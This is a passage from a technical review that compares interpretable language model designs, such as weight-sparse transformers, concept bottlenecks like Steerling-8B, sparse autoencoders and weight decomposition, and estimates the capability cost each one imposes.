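Drori blames the pruning method and doesn't conclude that sparse training is a dead end. Part of the problem may also be that Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues set them to their average activations. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but circuits found that way had about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their own circuits don't fully pass a stricter test, which replaces each removed node's activation with values it takes on other text. It is unclear whether sparse models would still have circuits one-sixteenth the size under a stricter pruning method.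 The ratio could rise or fall, because the dense circuits would change too.

### Explaining one weight at a time

A test of single weights avoids this problem, since it leaves the rest of the network in place. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes the procedure:

1. Set one weight to zero and record where in a large body of text the model's predictions change most.
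2. Show those places to a language model, which writes up to 100 short computer-checkable conditions for when the weight matters.
3. Restore the weight only where a condition holds. This should undo at least 75% of the damage.
4. Restore the weight only where the condition doesn't hold. This should undo at most 25%.

A condition also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions, because such a broad description explains little. The best condition counts as reliable only if it then holds across ten samples of new text.

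In one successful example, a weight in a model from Gao and colleagues matters at the words "import" and "from". Setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.00042 nats. Restoring it only at those two words removed the entire increase, while restoring it everywhere else removed none of it.

| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 15% |
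| Sparse, children's stories (Drori) | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories (Drori) | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on children's stories, where sparsity raised the share about sixfold. The shares depend heavily on which language model writes the conditions, varying by up to 30 percentage points on a more lenient version of the test, but the four models ranked in the same order whichever language model wrote them.

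Still, about 85% of the non-zero weights in the best model have no reliable explanation. Some of them barely affect the loss. Among the weights in sparse models that affect it most, about a quarter have a reliable explanation. The conditions can refer only to nearby tokens, so a weight that matters inside a long quotation, or in sentences about people, would count as unexplained even if it had a simple role. The true share of weights with simple roles could be higher.

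A weight can also pass the test without being understood, because the condition specifies when the weight matters but not what it computes. Looking at single weights can still correct a vague label. For example, in one neuron that seemed to detect numbers, some of the nine input weights mattered for single digits and others for two-digit or three-digit numbers.

### Building activations from a fixed list of codes

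A designer can also leave the weights dense and limit how many features are active at a time. In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) added a codebook, a long list of vectors called codes, to each layer of an existing network, then trained the network further so that it could adapt. The network replaces each layer's output with the sum of the few codes most similar to it. Each code is either on or off, so weak activations can't carry extra information as they did in the SoLU experiment.

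Limiting each attention head to eight active codes raised a 410-million-parameter language model's loss on Wikipedia text from 2.41 to 2.74. This was about the same as the 2.72 reached by an ordinary model with 160 million parameters, less than half the size. Raising the limit to 64 codes reduced the loss to 2.55 but left eight times as many active codes to interpret.

A smaller experiment shows the same trade-off more clearly. Tamkin and colleagues trained a network on sequences of moves between 100 states, where only 10 moves are valid from each state. With one code active at a time, individual codes identified single states with 97% precision, compared with 71% for the best neurons. Swapping in another state's code made the network continue as if it were in that state. But only 64% of this network's moves were valid, compared with 97% for the original network. With 128 codes active, 96%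 were valid. The detailed evidence that the codes are interpretable comes from the network with one active code, which was also the least capable.

### Computing feature directions instead of storing them

Mack and colleagues scaled up this approach with the ParityTransformer. Their larger model has 1.3 billion parameters and 2,048 channels. A bottleneck before each MLP has over 30,000 possible features, of which 48 can be active for any one token. The bottleneck outputs the sum of the active features' directions, each weighted by the feature's score. The MLP receives only this sum, so it can't use information that the 48 features don't carry.

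Storing learned directions for 32,768 features would take about 67 million parameters per layer, and detecting the features would take as many again. Across 24 layers, this would increase the model from 1.3 billion parameters to 4.5 billion. Mack and colleagues instead calculate each direction from the feature's number whenever the model needs it.

1. Write the feature's number in binary.
2. For each channel, a small fixed table selects some of the binary digits.
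3. If the selected digits include an even number of ones, the channel gets a plus sign. If the number is odd, it gets a minus sign.

In a network with four channels, the table might select no digits for the first channel, the last digit for the second, the first digit for the third, and both for the fourth. Feature 1 is 01 in binary, which gives the signs (+, −, +, −). Feature 2 is 10, which gives (+, +, −, −). The two agree on two channels and disagree on the other two, so their directions are perpendicular.

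With more features than channels, the features' directions must overlap somewhat, but Mack and colleagues keep the overlap small by using a table from the theory of error-correcting codes. They prove that with 2,048 channels, no two directions overlap by more than about 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1. The construction would allow up to four million features.

Checking every feature for every token would also be slow. The first 2,048 features are the channels, so their scores are already available. The model keeps the strongest 16, checks a fixed group of further features linked to each of them, and keeps the best 32 from those groups. A feature outside the groups stays off even if it would have matched the token well.

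The features' directions are fixed before training, but nobody chooses what the features mean. The rest of the network has to learn to use the directions. Mack and colleagues assume that any large set of nearly perpendicular directions would work, because sparsity is what makes features interpretable. They leave attention unrestricted. In early experiments, putting the bottleneck before attention gave a similar loss but made the features harder to interpret.

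### The tax at two sizes

The calculation that gave a tax of about 8 for the larger model gives about 14 for the smaller one.

| | 205 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens for the ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
| Tokens for an ordinary model with about the same loss | 2.13 billion | 3.0 billion |
| Ratio of tokens | 9.4 | 6.7 |
| Ratio of time per token | 1.47 | 1.22 |
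| Total | about 14 | about 8 |

In their introduction, Mack and colleagues attribute the whole range of 8 to 14 to the larger model, but the 14 seems to come from the smaller model.

The two columns aren't quite comparable. Training normally ends with a phase in which the weight updates shrink, which lowers the loss considerably. The large ordinary model completed this phase, but the small one never reached it, because it hit the target loss and stopped after 2.13 billion tokens of a 10-billion-token schedule. When Mack and colleagues stopped a large ordinary model early in the same way, it needed 6.82 billion tokens instead of 3.0 billion. If a full schedule reduced the small model's token count by the same proportion, to about 0.94 billion, the tax at that size would be about 31 instead of 14.

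A version of the small model with a third level of features matches the ordinary model's loss more closely, at 3.133 against 3.135. It took 2.06 times as long per token and about 19 times as long in total, even before correcting for the schedule.

The large ordinary model trained on only about two tokens per parameter, so a smaller ordinary model trained for longer might have reached the same loss with less compute. That would raise the tax at 1.3 billion parameters too.

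### What two sizes can show about larger models

In the published figures, the tax fell from 14 to 8 as the model grew about sixfold. Part of this decline will probably continue, because the bottleneck takes up a smaller share of the computation as the rest of the network grows. That shrinking share explains why the time per token fell from 1.47 to 1.22 times that of an ordinary model.

The fall in the ratio of tokens is harder to interpret because both ParityTransformers trained on 20 billion tokens, about 98 per parameter for the small model and 15 for the large one. The small model was therefore much closer to the lowest loss it could reach, where a given gap in loss corresponds to a larger gap in compute. Training both sizes for the same number of tokens per parameter would show how much of the improvement comes from size.

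Two model sizes are also too few to establish how the tax changes with scale. It may keep falling by the same proportion with each doubling in size, in which case it will reach 2 at about 180 billion parameters, or it may be levelling off at 7. The published figures fit both equally well. Training the larger ParityTransformer cost about $640 in computing time, so adding a third size would be fairly cheap.

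### How its features compare with sparse autoencoders

The best reason to accept this loss of capability would be that features built into a network are more useful than features that a sparse autoencoder extracts afterwards. The evidence is mixed. Besides the small lead on sparse probing and the larger deficit on automated interpretability, Mack and colleagues report almost no feature absorption, a common fault of autoencoders in which a general feature, such as "starts with S", fails to activate on a word like "snake" because a more specific feature activates instead.

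They also tested how well the features control the model's answers. For a sentence like "The nurse said that", they edited a few features to make the model switch from "she" to "he". On this task and two others, editing the built-in features changed more answers than making the same number of edits to autoencoder features.

But the method of counting edits favours the ParityTransformer. Replacing one active feature with another counted as one edit in the ParityTransformer but two in an autoencoder, one to switch off the old feature and one to switch on the new one. Since the tests allowed only one, two or four edits, this might account for much of the difference. One of the three tasks also had only 17 to 23 usable examples per run.

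In a further test, the researchers strengthened features to push each model's writing towards a topic. The ParityTransformer reached a higher peak topic score than the ordinary model, 0.23 against 0.18, though both are very low on a scale from 0 to 2. Its writing also stayed more fluent. They adjusted features in every layer of the ParityTransformer but in only one layer of the ordinary model, because those settings worked best for each.

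Most of these tests used a version of the larger model with extra penalties to make its features clearer. This version had a loss of 2.842, compared with 2.808 for the version used to calculate the tax and 2.828 for the ordinary model. Its tax is therefore slightly higher than the matched losses suggest.

The ParityTransformer loses far less capability than weight-sparse training does, but it provides a different kind of interpretability. A reader can list the features that enter an MLP. The MLP's weights are still dense, though, so the calculation from one set of features to the next can be as hard to follow as in an ordinary model.

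### Removing attention links from a finished model

A method that takes less compute starts with a trained model and simplifies only its attention. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) give each attention head a gate for every pair of tokens. A closed gate stops that head from passing information between the two tokens. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss near a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss falls below the target and eases when the loss rises above it.

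In OLMo-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, only 0.44% of the links stayed open. In the much smaller GPT-2, 0.22% did, so most tokens received nothing through a typical head. Explaining 90% of the model's preference for the right answer on simple tasks took up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components in the sparse models.

Draye and colleagues describe the original loss as preserved, but they set their targets slightly above it, at 3.50 instead of 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 instead of 2.25 for OLMo-7B. The extra training takes little compute, but a gap of 0.04 nats isn't negligible in a well-trained model. With a reducible loss of 0.5 and a scaling exponent of 0.1, an ordinary model could reach the same loss with less than half the training compute.

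The method also leaves the MLPs unchanged, including their mixed neurons, so it complements the parity bottleneck, which covers the MLPs but not attention. A model with both would show whether their losses in capability add, multiply or partly overlap.

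## Models trained to predict through named concepts

In a concept bottleneck, people choose the concepts before training and the network learns to score them. With sparse connections and sparse features, people have to work out what each part of a network means after training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method under that name. One of its networks identified bird species from photographs by first scoring attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. Another graded arthritis in knee X-rays by first scoring signs a radiologist would look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In both networks, a simpler second step then turned the scores into an answer.

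Koh and colleagues found that their models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on both tasks. A user could also correct a score, for example by telling the knee model that an X-ray shows no bone spurs, and these corrections made the final answers more accurate.

### Too few concepts, or too much in each score

A bottleneck loses capability when its concepts leave out something the task needs. Let X be the input, C the concept values computed from it, and Y the correct answer. A perfect predictor that sees only C still has a higher loss than one that sees X, by

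extra loss = H(Y | C) − H(Y | X) = I(X; Y | C)

H measures the uncertainty that remains about the answer. I(X; Y | C) is the information about the answer that the input contains and the concepts don't. It is a lower bound on the tax, because no training method can reduce it without changing the concepts.

Suppose a language model describes both "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" with the same two concepts, geography and capital cities. If the two sentences are equally common, the best the model can do is give Paris and Rome a probability of one half each. That adds 0.69 nats to the loss on the next token.

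The opposite problem is leakage, where a score carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Because a score can usually take any value between 0 and 1, a bird network could give one red-winged species 0.97 for "red wings" and another 0.93, and its final step could learn to tell them apart by the difference. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. Such a model's arithmetic would be correct, but anyone who trusted the label would misunderstand the prediction.

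As with SoLU, when a model gets around the constraint, the loss of capability looks smaller than it is. Training both steps together encourages leakage, because it adjusts the concept scores to carry any information that improves the final prediction. Koh and colleagues could avoid that pressure by training the steps separately and giving the second one the correct concept labels.

Many later designs add a side channel, a route from input to output that bypasses the named concepts. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes this as trading some fidelity for capability. The concepts then no longer fully determine the answer. A doctor could correct the score for bone spurs and see no change in the grade, because the side channel also carried information about the spurs.

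CB-LLM, a language model that the survey covers, uses adversarial training to remove concept information from its side channel. This reduces duplication, but the channel can still carry information that none of the named concepts cover. Another repair gives each concept a vector instead of one number, which allows finer distinctions within a concept but leaves more room for leakage.

### How Steerling-8B got its concepts

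Madsen and colleagues work at Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models. To train Steerling-8B, published in August 2026, they needed a list of concepts that covered web pages, science, mathematics and computer code. They found no suitable list, so they built one in three steps.

1. A language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, which produced about 14 million different tags.
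2. An algorithm grouped the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters. The team discarded the incoherent ones, and a language model named the rest and merged near-duplicates.
3. A smaller model learned to predict the resulting 33,732 labels and applied them to about 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

Making the model interpretable also requires compute for labelling, which the scaling study leaves out. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the labelling model, with 0.6 billion parameters, would have used about 2 × 10²¹ operations. That is 2% to 3% of Steerling-8B's training compute. For a smaller model trained on the same text, labelling would take the same compute but be a larger share of the training compute.

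The names seem reasonable. Nine people saw lists of words associated with 100 of the concepts, without the names. They found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and rated 17% as incoherent. In a second round covering 34 concepts, people who didn't know where each name came from rated the automatic names 3.98 out of 5 on average, and names written by other people 3.50.

The labels on individual passages fit less closely. A language model rated how well the predicted labels fitted, and the average score was 2.94, on a scale where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present".

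### Known, unknown and residual

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. Instead of always predicting the next token, it fills in hidden tokens within blocks of 64. Its 32-layer transformer produces a list of 4,096 numbers, h, for each token, which an ordinary model would convert directly into a score for every possible token. The concept module first splits the list into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual

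Every concept has a direction in the 4,096-dimensional space. The known part is the sum of the named concepts' directions, each multiplied by that concept's score. The unknown part is a similar sum over 101,196 unlabelled concepts that the model learns in training. The residual is whatever remains. The final layer is linear, so each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from these three parts.

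Madsen and colleagues define the residual so that adding it back restores the original h. The split is therefore exact, and the module doesn't restrict what the model can predict. Any trained transformer could be rewritten in this form with its entire prediction in the residual. The method can reduce capability only through the training pressures that move predictions into the concepts and through the module's extra computation.

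Training minimises the sum of four losses.

- The language modelling loss measures how well the model predicts the hidden tokens.
- The concept loss compares the concept scores with the labels. A label applies to a whole passage, so the model combines its scores for the hidden tokens into the chance that at least one expresses the concept. Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 give 1 − 0.9 · 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.784.
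- The reconstruction loss pushes the unknown part to match what is left of h after subtracting the correct known concepts.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts.

In pretraining, the reconstruction and independence losses adjust only the component that scores unknown concepts, not the transformer. This may be one reason the constraint reduces capability so little.

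Two other measures do affect the transformer. Training randomly drops the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in the next stage, so the model can't rely on it completely. Training also replaces the model's concept scores with the correct labels part of the time, to discourage leakage. When the team phased out these replacements early in a small test, capability didn't change, but the match between concept directions and their names stalled at about 2.6 out of 5 instead of rising to 3.7.

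### How much passes through the names

The team also trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without the residual, so that every prediction had to pass through the known and unknown concepts. Its loss was much higher than with the residual. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible of four endings, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Random guessing gives 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's advantage over chance. Madsen and colleagues kept the residual for this reason.

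This design is the closest in the study to a strict bottleneck, and it lost a lot of capability even with three unnamed concepts for every named one. Part of the loss may have come from compressing the table that stores the unnamed concepts, since an uncompressed version relied less on the residual. A design with more capacity might do better.

In Steerling-8B before instruction tuning, concepts account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to token scores. But this figure combines known and unknown concepts, so it doesn't show how much comes from named concepts. It also ignores signs. If known concepts add 5 to a token's score, unknown concepts subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, concepts account for 10/11, or 91%, by this measure, even though their contributions cancel and the net score equals the residual.

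Steering provides a more direct test, because adding a named concept's direction should make the model write about that concept. Before the researchers trained the model specifically for steering, about a third of the concepts never became active, however strong the steering was. Steering produced more of the target concept than prompting for it (1.07 against 0.91 out of 2), but the writing was much worse (0.97 against 1.59). Further training raised the steering scores to 1.25 for the concept and 1.06 for quality.

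The named directions therefore influence the output, but the transformer that computes their scores remains opaque, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim to explain its internal workings. For example, a reader can see that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of "olive", but not how the model decided that the passage was about food.

### The scaling study

To measure the tax, the team trained next-token and diffusion models, each with and without the concept module. For each of these four families, they set four compute budgets and trained several model sizes at each budget. They then fitted curves to the results. The ranges in brackets are 90% intervals.

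| Family | Exponent for loss | Exponent for best model size | Loss floor, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 (−0.062 to −0.058) | 0.528 (0.50 to 0.55) | 1.86 (1.52 to 1.93) |
| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 (−0.072 to −0.067) | 0.621 (0.58 to 0.70) | 1.19 (0.49 to 1.59) |
| Diffusion | −0.053 (−0.057 to −0.049) | 0.632 (0.54 to 0.71) | 2.66 (1.95 to 2.84) |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 (−0.075 to −0.069) | 0.686 or 0.503 | 1.94 (0.14 to 2.47) |

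The paper gives two different values for the best-size exponent of diffusion models with concepts, one in its text and one in a table.

Taken literally, the fits imply that interpretability brings a benefit that grows with compute. The concept models have more negative loss exponents, which means that their loss falls faster as compute grows. With each tenfold increase in compute, it would fall by an extra 2% for next-token models and an extra 4% for diffusion models. Madsen and colleagues instead conclude that interpretability imposes a small, fixed offset, "not a scaling tax".

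The concept list is probably too big for the smallest models, as the team suggests. By the paper's formula, the module nearly triples the compute per token for the smallest network but adds only about 3% for Steerling-8B. This handicap shrinks as model size increases, which makes the concept models' curve steeper. The curve may not stay steeper once the handicap has almost gone.

The loss floors are also hard to believe, because both next-token families predict the same kind of text, and adding a concept module can't make that text 0.66 nats more predictable. Within each pair, the intervals for the floors overlap. For diffusion models, the floor also depends on how researchers estimate the loss. Four methods applied to the same ordinary models gave floors from 1.9 to 3.4 nats.

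The compute budgets in the sweep run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although the paper describes the range as three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, about 250 times the largest budget in the sweep.

Even if the offset in loss were fixed, the compute multiplier would grow as loss fell. The paper doesn't give the offset in nats, but with an offset of 0.05 nats and a scaling exponent of 0.1, the multiplier would rise from 1.6 at a reducible loss of 1.0 to 6.2 at 0.25.

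### What the 8B model adds

Steerling-8B reached a loss of 2.72. The curve fitted to the small concept models had predicted 2.61, which is fairly close for such a large extrapolation and much closer than the 2.25 predicted by a power law with no floor. But this compares a concept model only with other concept models, so it can't show how the concepts affected the loss.

An error of 0.11 nats also corresponds to a large difference in compute, a factor of about 3 to 5 under the fitted floor, depending on whether the scaling exponent is 0.14 or 0.1. An error that large could hide a substantial loss of capability caused by making the model interpretable.

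The most useful test would compare Steerling-8B with an 8B model trained on the same data without the concept module. The benchmark tables include no such control, only six models from other groups that used 2 to 16 times as much compute. Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks and those six models averaged 57.8%, which is the basis for the claim that it came within about 10%. The best of the six, OLMo 2 7B, scored 67.3%. The gap was wider after instruction tuning, when Steerling-8B averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, about a quarter below the 45.4% average of five tuned models.

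The team also points out that Steerling-8B beat the models with the most similar budgets, LLaMA2 7B and DeepSeek 7B. Its lead comes entirely from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where it scored 44.4% against 13.1% for LLaMA2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. Without GSM8K, Steerling-8B averages 52.9%, slightly below LLaMA2's 54.0% and DeepSeek's 54.6%. Much of the mathematics score comes from the data used in the second stage of training. In a trial of that stage, a mixture with extra mathematics raised the score from 14% to 44%.

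Some of the model's weaknesses also have little to do with concepts. The team attributes the model's low scores after pretraining to a schedule that hid too many tokens and a lack of mathematics and code in the training data. These problems could make interpretability seem to reduce capability more than it does. Better data could have the opposite effect when the model is compared with older ones.

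Guide Labs has a commercial interest in showing that interpretable models are competitive, and it designed the measures and ran the tests itself. Still, its tests on matched pairs of small models suggest that a concept module with a residual doesn't noticeably worsen how loss scales with compute, at budgets up to about 3 × 10²⁰ operations. They don't show whether this holds at 8 billion parameters, or when more of each prediction has to go through named concepts.

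### A claim that the trade-off is a design fault

Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Standard Interpretable Model*. They call the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "an artefact of model design" and report that their interpretable language models match equivalent opaque ones. Barbiero works at IBM Research, and most of the others work at universities. They too have a stake in the result, because they are testing their own theory.

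The theory sets three conditions for a model to be interpretable to a particular user. The model must use each concept as the user understands it. The concepts must fully determine the output. And the model must combine the concepts in ways simple enough for the user to follow, which would rule out a rule with a thousand conditions.

With a fixed list of concepts, the second condition again puts a lower bound on the loss. If the concepts omit something that helps predict the answer, a model that meets the condition must do worse than one that uses the whole input. Using a rich enough set of concepts or adding a residual avoids this. Barbiero and colleagues discuss residuals at length, including how to protect the interpretable part of a model from them. Their claim is therefore most plausible for models in which some of the prediction doesn't have to pass through the concepts.

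Steerling-8B would also have difficulty meeting the third condition. After pretraining, the team limited each prediction to 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. A person would have to consider up to 160 contributions to a single token, most of them from unnamed concepts.

### The price when nothing can go round

In *Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?*, Boufouss, Pommeret and colleagues (2026) tested a model with no side channel. The task is natural language inference (NLI), deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their classifier never sees either text.

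1. One language model breaks both texts into simple statements.
2. Another converts each statement into triples such as (girl, CapableOf, play), using only 28 types of relation.
3. A fixed procedure adds related facts from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, such as (girl, IsA, child).
4. A language model with 0.8 billion parameters reads the triples and chooses an answer.

If the first text describes girls playing football in a park and the second says that children are outdoors, an auditor can check the dozen or so triples behind the answer. The triples also leave less room for leakage than the scores in a jointly trained bottleneck, because the models that write the triples are not trained to predict the final answer.

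Boufouss and colleagues trained the same 0.8-billion-parameter model on the original texts and treated the difference in accuracy as the loss due to interpretability. SNLI, the easier dataset, consists mostly of short image captions and statements about them. ANLI has longer passages, and its writers spent three rounds looking for examples that would fool a strong model. The last column is calculated using one third as the score from guessing.

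| Test | Triples only | Text | Price, in points | Share of the text model's lead over guessing that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.7% | 91.6% | 1.9 | 97% |
| ANLI, round 1 | 56.5% | 70.4% | 13.9 | 63% |
| ANLI, round 2 | 46.2% | 57.2% | 11.0 | 54% |
| ANLI, round 3 | 46.3% | 55.3% | 9.0 | 59% |

The loss of accuracy on SNLI may be small partly because the dataset is easy. Boufouss and colleagues cite earlier work in which a simple classifier scored 67% by reading only the second text of each pair. On ANLI, the answer often depends on a detail that the triples lose. For example, "in 1953" and "since 1953" become the same triple, so no classifier can recover the difference. The triples also have no good way to express "taller than", "at least three" or "may".

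Boufouss and colleagues added about 600,000 pairs of texts from other datasets to the training data, but accuracy on ANLI rose by an average of only 0.6 points. They conclude that the representation, rather than a shortage of data, limits accuracy.

Some of the gap may still come from mistakes in writing the triples. The model that splits up the texts got stuck repeating itself on 7% of ANLI sentences, and the repair could delete real facts. The researchers didn't measure how many such errors reached the classifier, so a better converter might narrow the gap without new types of relation. Most of the results also come from single training runs, though chance is unlikely to explain a gap of 9 to 14 points.

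Besides losing accuracy, the pipeline takes far more computation to run than the text model, because a model with nine billion parameters writes the triples for a classifier less than a tenth of its size. An auditor can find a false triple but can't follow how the classifier weighs the true ones, because the classifier is an ordinary neural network. The researchers haven't yet tested whether people can correct wrong answers by editing the triples.

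When the classifier received both the text and the triples, its accuracy on SNLI was 92.1%, half a point higher than with text alone. This gain is smaller than the 1.2-point spread among three runs of the triples-only model, so it could easily be chance. A classifier that receives the text can also ignore the triples, in which case they would no longer explain its answer.

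## Explaining an ordinary network after training instead

A developer can also train an ordinary network and then try to translate it into a form that people can follow. Users still get the original network, so they lose no capability. The translation is also evidence about whether an equally capable legible model exists. If someone rewrote a whole network in legible parts and its loss didn't change, that would show that a legible model can match the original's loss. If the loss rose by 0.1 nats, that would show that a legible model can come within 0.1 nats of the original, and a better translation might reduce the difference.

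The argument works only if the translation can run by itself and is no larger than the original network. If it were larger, making the network interpretable would still take extra computation. No current method produces such a translation.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The most common translation tool is the sparse autoencoder. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a separate module that researchers attach to a trained model, one layer at a time, without changing the model's weights.

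1. Run the model on a large body of text and record x, the list of activations at one layer, for every token.
2. An encoder gives x a score for each feature on a long list.
3. Most of the scores become zero. Some designs keep only the highest few, while others penalise the total.
4. Each feature has a direction. A decoder multiplies the directions of the active features by their scores and adds them up, which gives an approximate copy of x.
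5. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make the copy more accurate.

The version with a penalty minimises

(squared distance between x and its copy) + λ · (sum of the scores)

The autoencoder learns its features without being given meanings for them. A person or a language model then labels each feature by reading passages that activate it.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a language model with about 2.6 billion parameters. The autoencoders turned each list of 2,304 activations into 73,728 possible features, with 80 to 320 active at a time. An autoencoder of that size has about 340 million weights. Putting one at each of the model's 26 layers would take about 8.8 billion weights, more than three times as many as the model itself has.

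Even an autoencoder that reproduced the activations perfectly would make only the activations easier to interpret. The dense weights that turn one layer's features into the next layer's would be as hard to follow as before. Retraining an autoencoder from a different random start can also produce different features, an instability that Barez and colleagues list among the known faults of autoencoders.

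### Substituting the copy for the original

Researchers measure how much an autoencoder leaves out by replacing the model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction of them and checking how much the loss rises.

They often report the result as the share of loss recovered, where 0% means the copy is no better than a list of zeros. This scale can make a large gap look small. Suppose zeros would raise a model's loss from 2 nats to 10, and the autoencoder's copy raises it to 2.08. The autoencoder has recovered 99% of the loss. But if the original model's reducible loss is 0.5 and the scaling exponent is 0.1, an ordinary model could match the patched one with less than a quarter of the original's training compute.

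A more informative measure is how far into its training the original model had the same loss as the patched model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4, with the activations at a single layer replaced by a 16-million-feature autoencoder, predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its pretraining.

That suggests a compute multiplier of 10, and the true figure is probably higher. A large model stopped a tenth of the way through its training usually does worse than a smaller model designed for that amount of compute, so an ordinary model could probably match the patched GPT-4 with less than 10% of GPT-4's training compute. Replacing more layers would also add more errors.

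### Splitting the weights into simple parts

Bushnaq and colleagues break down the network's weights instead of its activations. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, each of which reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. For example, one of these matrices might read the first number of the input and add twice that number to the fifth number of the output.

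Their method, called VPD, trains the parts to meet several requirements at once.

- The parts add up to the original weights, apart from a small remainder.
- The model needs as few parts as possible for any one token. A second network estimates which ones it needs.
- Switching off or weakening the other parts, in any combination, leaves the output almost unchanged. Training tests random combinations, and also ones that an algorithm has picked to do as much damage as possible.

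The last requirement stops training from producing a lookup table, in which each part reproduces the model's output on one training text and does nothing else useful. Switching on only the right part for each text would give a perfect score but reveal nothing about how the model works. The requirement prevents this because the parts for other texts can also be on, and they would spoil the output.

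The team applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD used about 10,000 parts for the whole model, excluding the tables that convert tokens to activations and back, and an average of 205 parts for each token.

| What is switched on | Loss | Point in the original's pretraining with the same loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82.4% |
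| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Every part with an estimated importance above zero | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With all the parts on, the loss is almost the same as the original's, but nobody could follow 10,000 parts at once. The fourth row is closer to what a reader would study, and its loss is 0.23 nats higher, a level the original reached with about one-eighth of its pretraining. Late in training, even small gaps in loss correspond to a lot of pretraining. In the second row, a rise of only 0.01 nats is equivalent to losing almost a fifth of it.

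These are the best figures of this kind, mainly because few others have been reported. When VPD replaces nearly all of a small model, it recovers about as much as the autoencoder did at one layer of GPT-4. But Bushnaq and colleagues warn that this comparison assumes the two models were trained with about the same compute efficiency.

The researchers also compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble autoencoders but approximate an MLP's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. When each method replaced all four MLPs, VPD raised the loss less for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained both methods on the same objectives.

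The collection of parts can't run without the original model, so it isn't a separate interpretable model. An ordinary transformer selects the needed parts, using the original model's activations from every layer as input.

### Parts that turn out to matter

The choice of needed parts is also unreliable. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for damaging combinations of the supposedly unneeded parts. The predictions differed from the original network's by an average of 0.83 nats after 20 search steps and 40 nats after 320, by which point the output had nothing in common with the original's.

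They argue that complete robustness isn't necessarily desirable, because a very strict search can sometimes exploit random interference from idle parts to rule out translations that seem valid. Their example is a theoretical toy case, and they admit they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough.

In one case study, the model has to close the angle bracket in the expression `< u , v >`. An explanation with 14 parts gives the right answer if every other part of the model is off, but fails completely if the search can switch some of those parts back on. For the same expression cut off after `u`, an explanation that could withstand a search had 162 parts. The 14-part explanation is much easier to read, but it leaves out most of what the model does.

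In a more practical test, the researchers edited the model by hand. They found a part that is active at the start of emoticons such as `:)` and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them as surprised faces. The edit worked, but a standard retraining method made the same change with fewer side effects when given 947 examples. With only 10 examples, retraining had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers say they picked a favourable example.

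### Does weight decomposition work on larger models?

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tested VPD on one weight matrix from each of three larger models. They gave a language model four passages that activated a part and one that didn't, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
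|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

VPD did no better than guessing on the two largest models. Cao and colleagues' own method trains a sparse autoencoder and a set of weight parts together, so that each part switches on with one feature. It also trains the parts to reproduce the output of their original matrix, which is easier in a deep network than training them on the final output of the whole model, as VPD does.

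They ran the comparison themselves, and VPD may do better when it can decompose a whole model. Their method also drops the requirement that idle parts can be on or off in any combination, because that requirement had mixed or negative effects on their scores. Without it, the method has less protection against parts that fit the data but don't correspond to anything in the network. The odd-one-out test can't detect this problem, and it doesn't measure how much capability the parts preserve.

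### Bridges from a sparse model to a dense one

Gao and colleagues tried to use their weight-sparse transformers, in which very few connections remain, to explain an existing dense model. They trained the sparse model alongside the dense one and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and one before each MLP.

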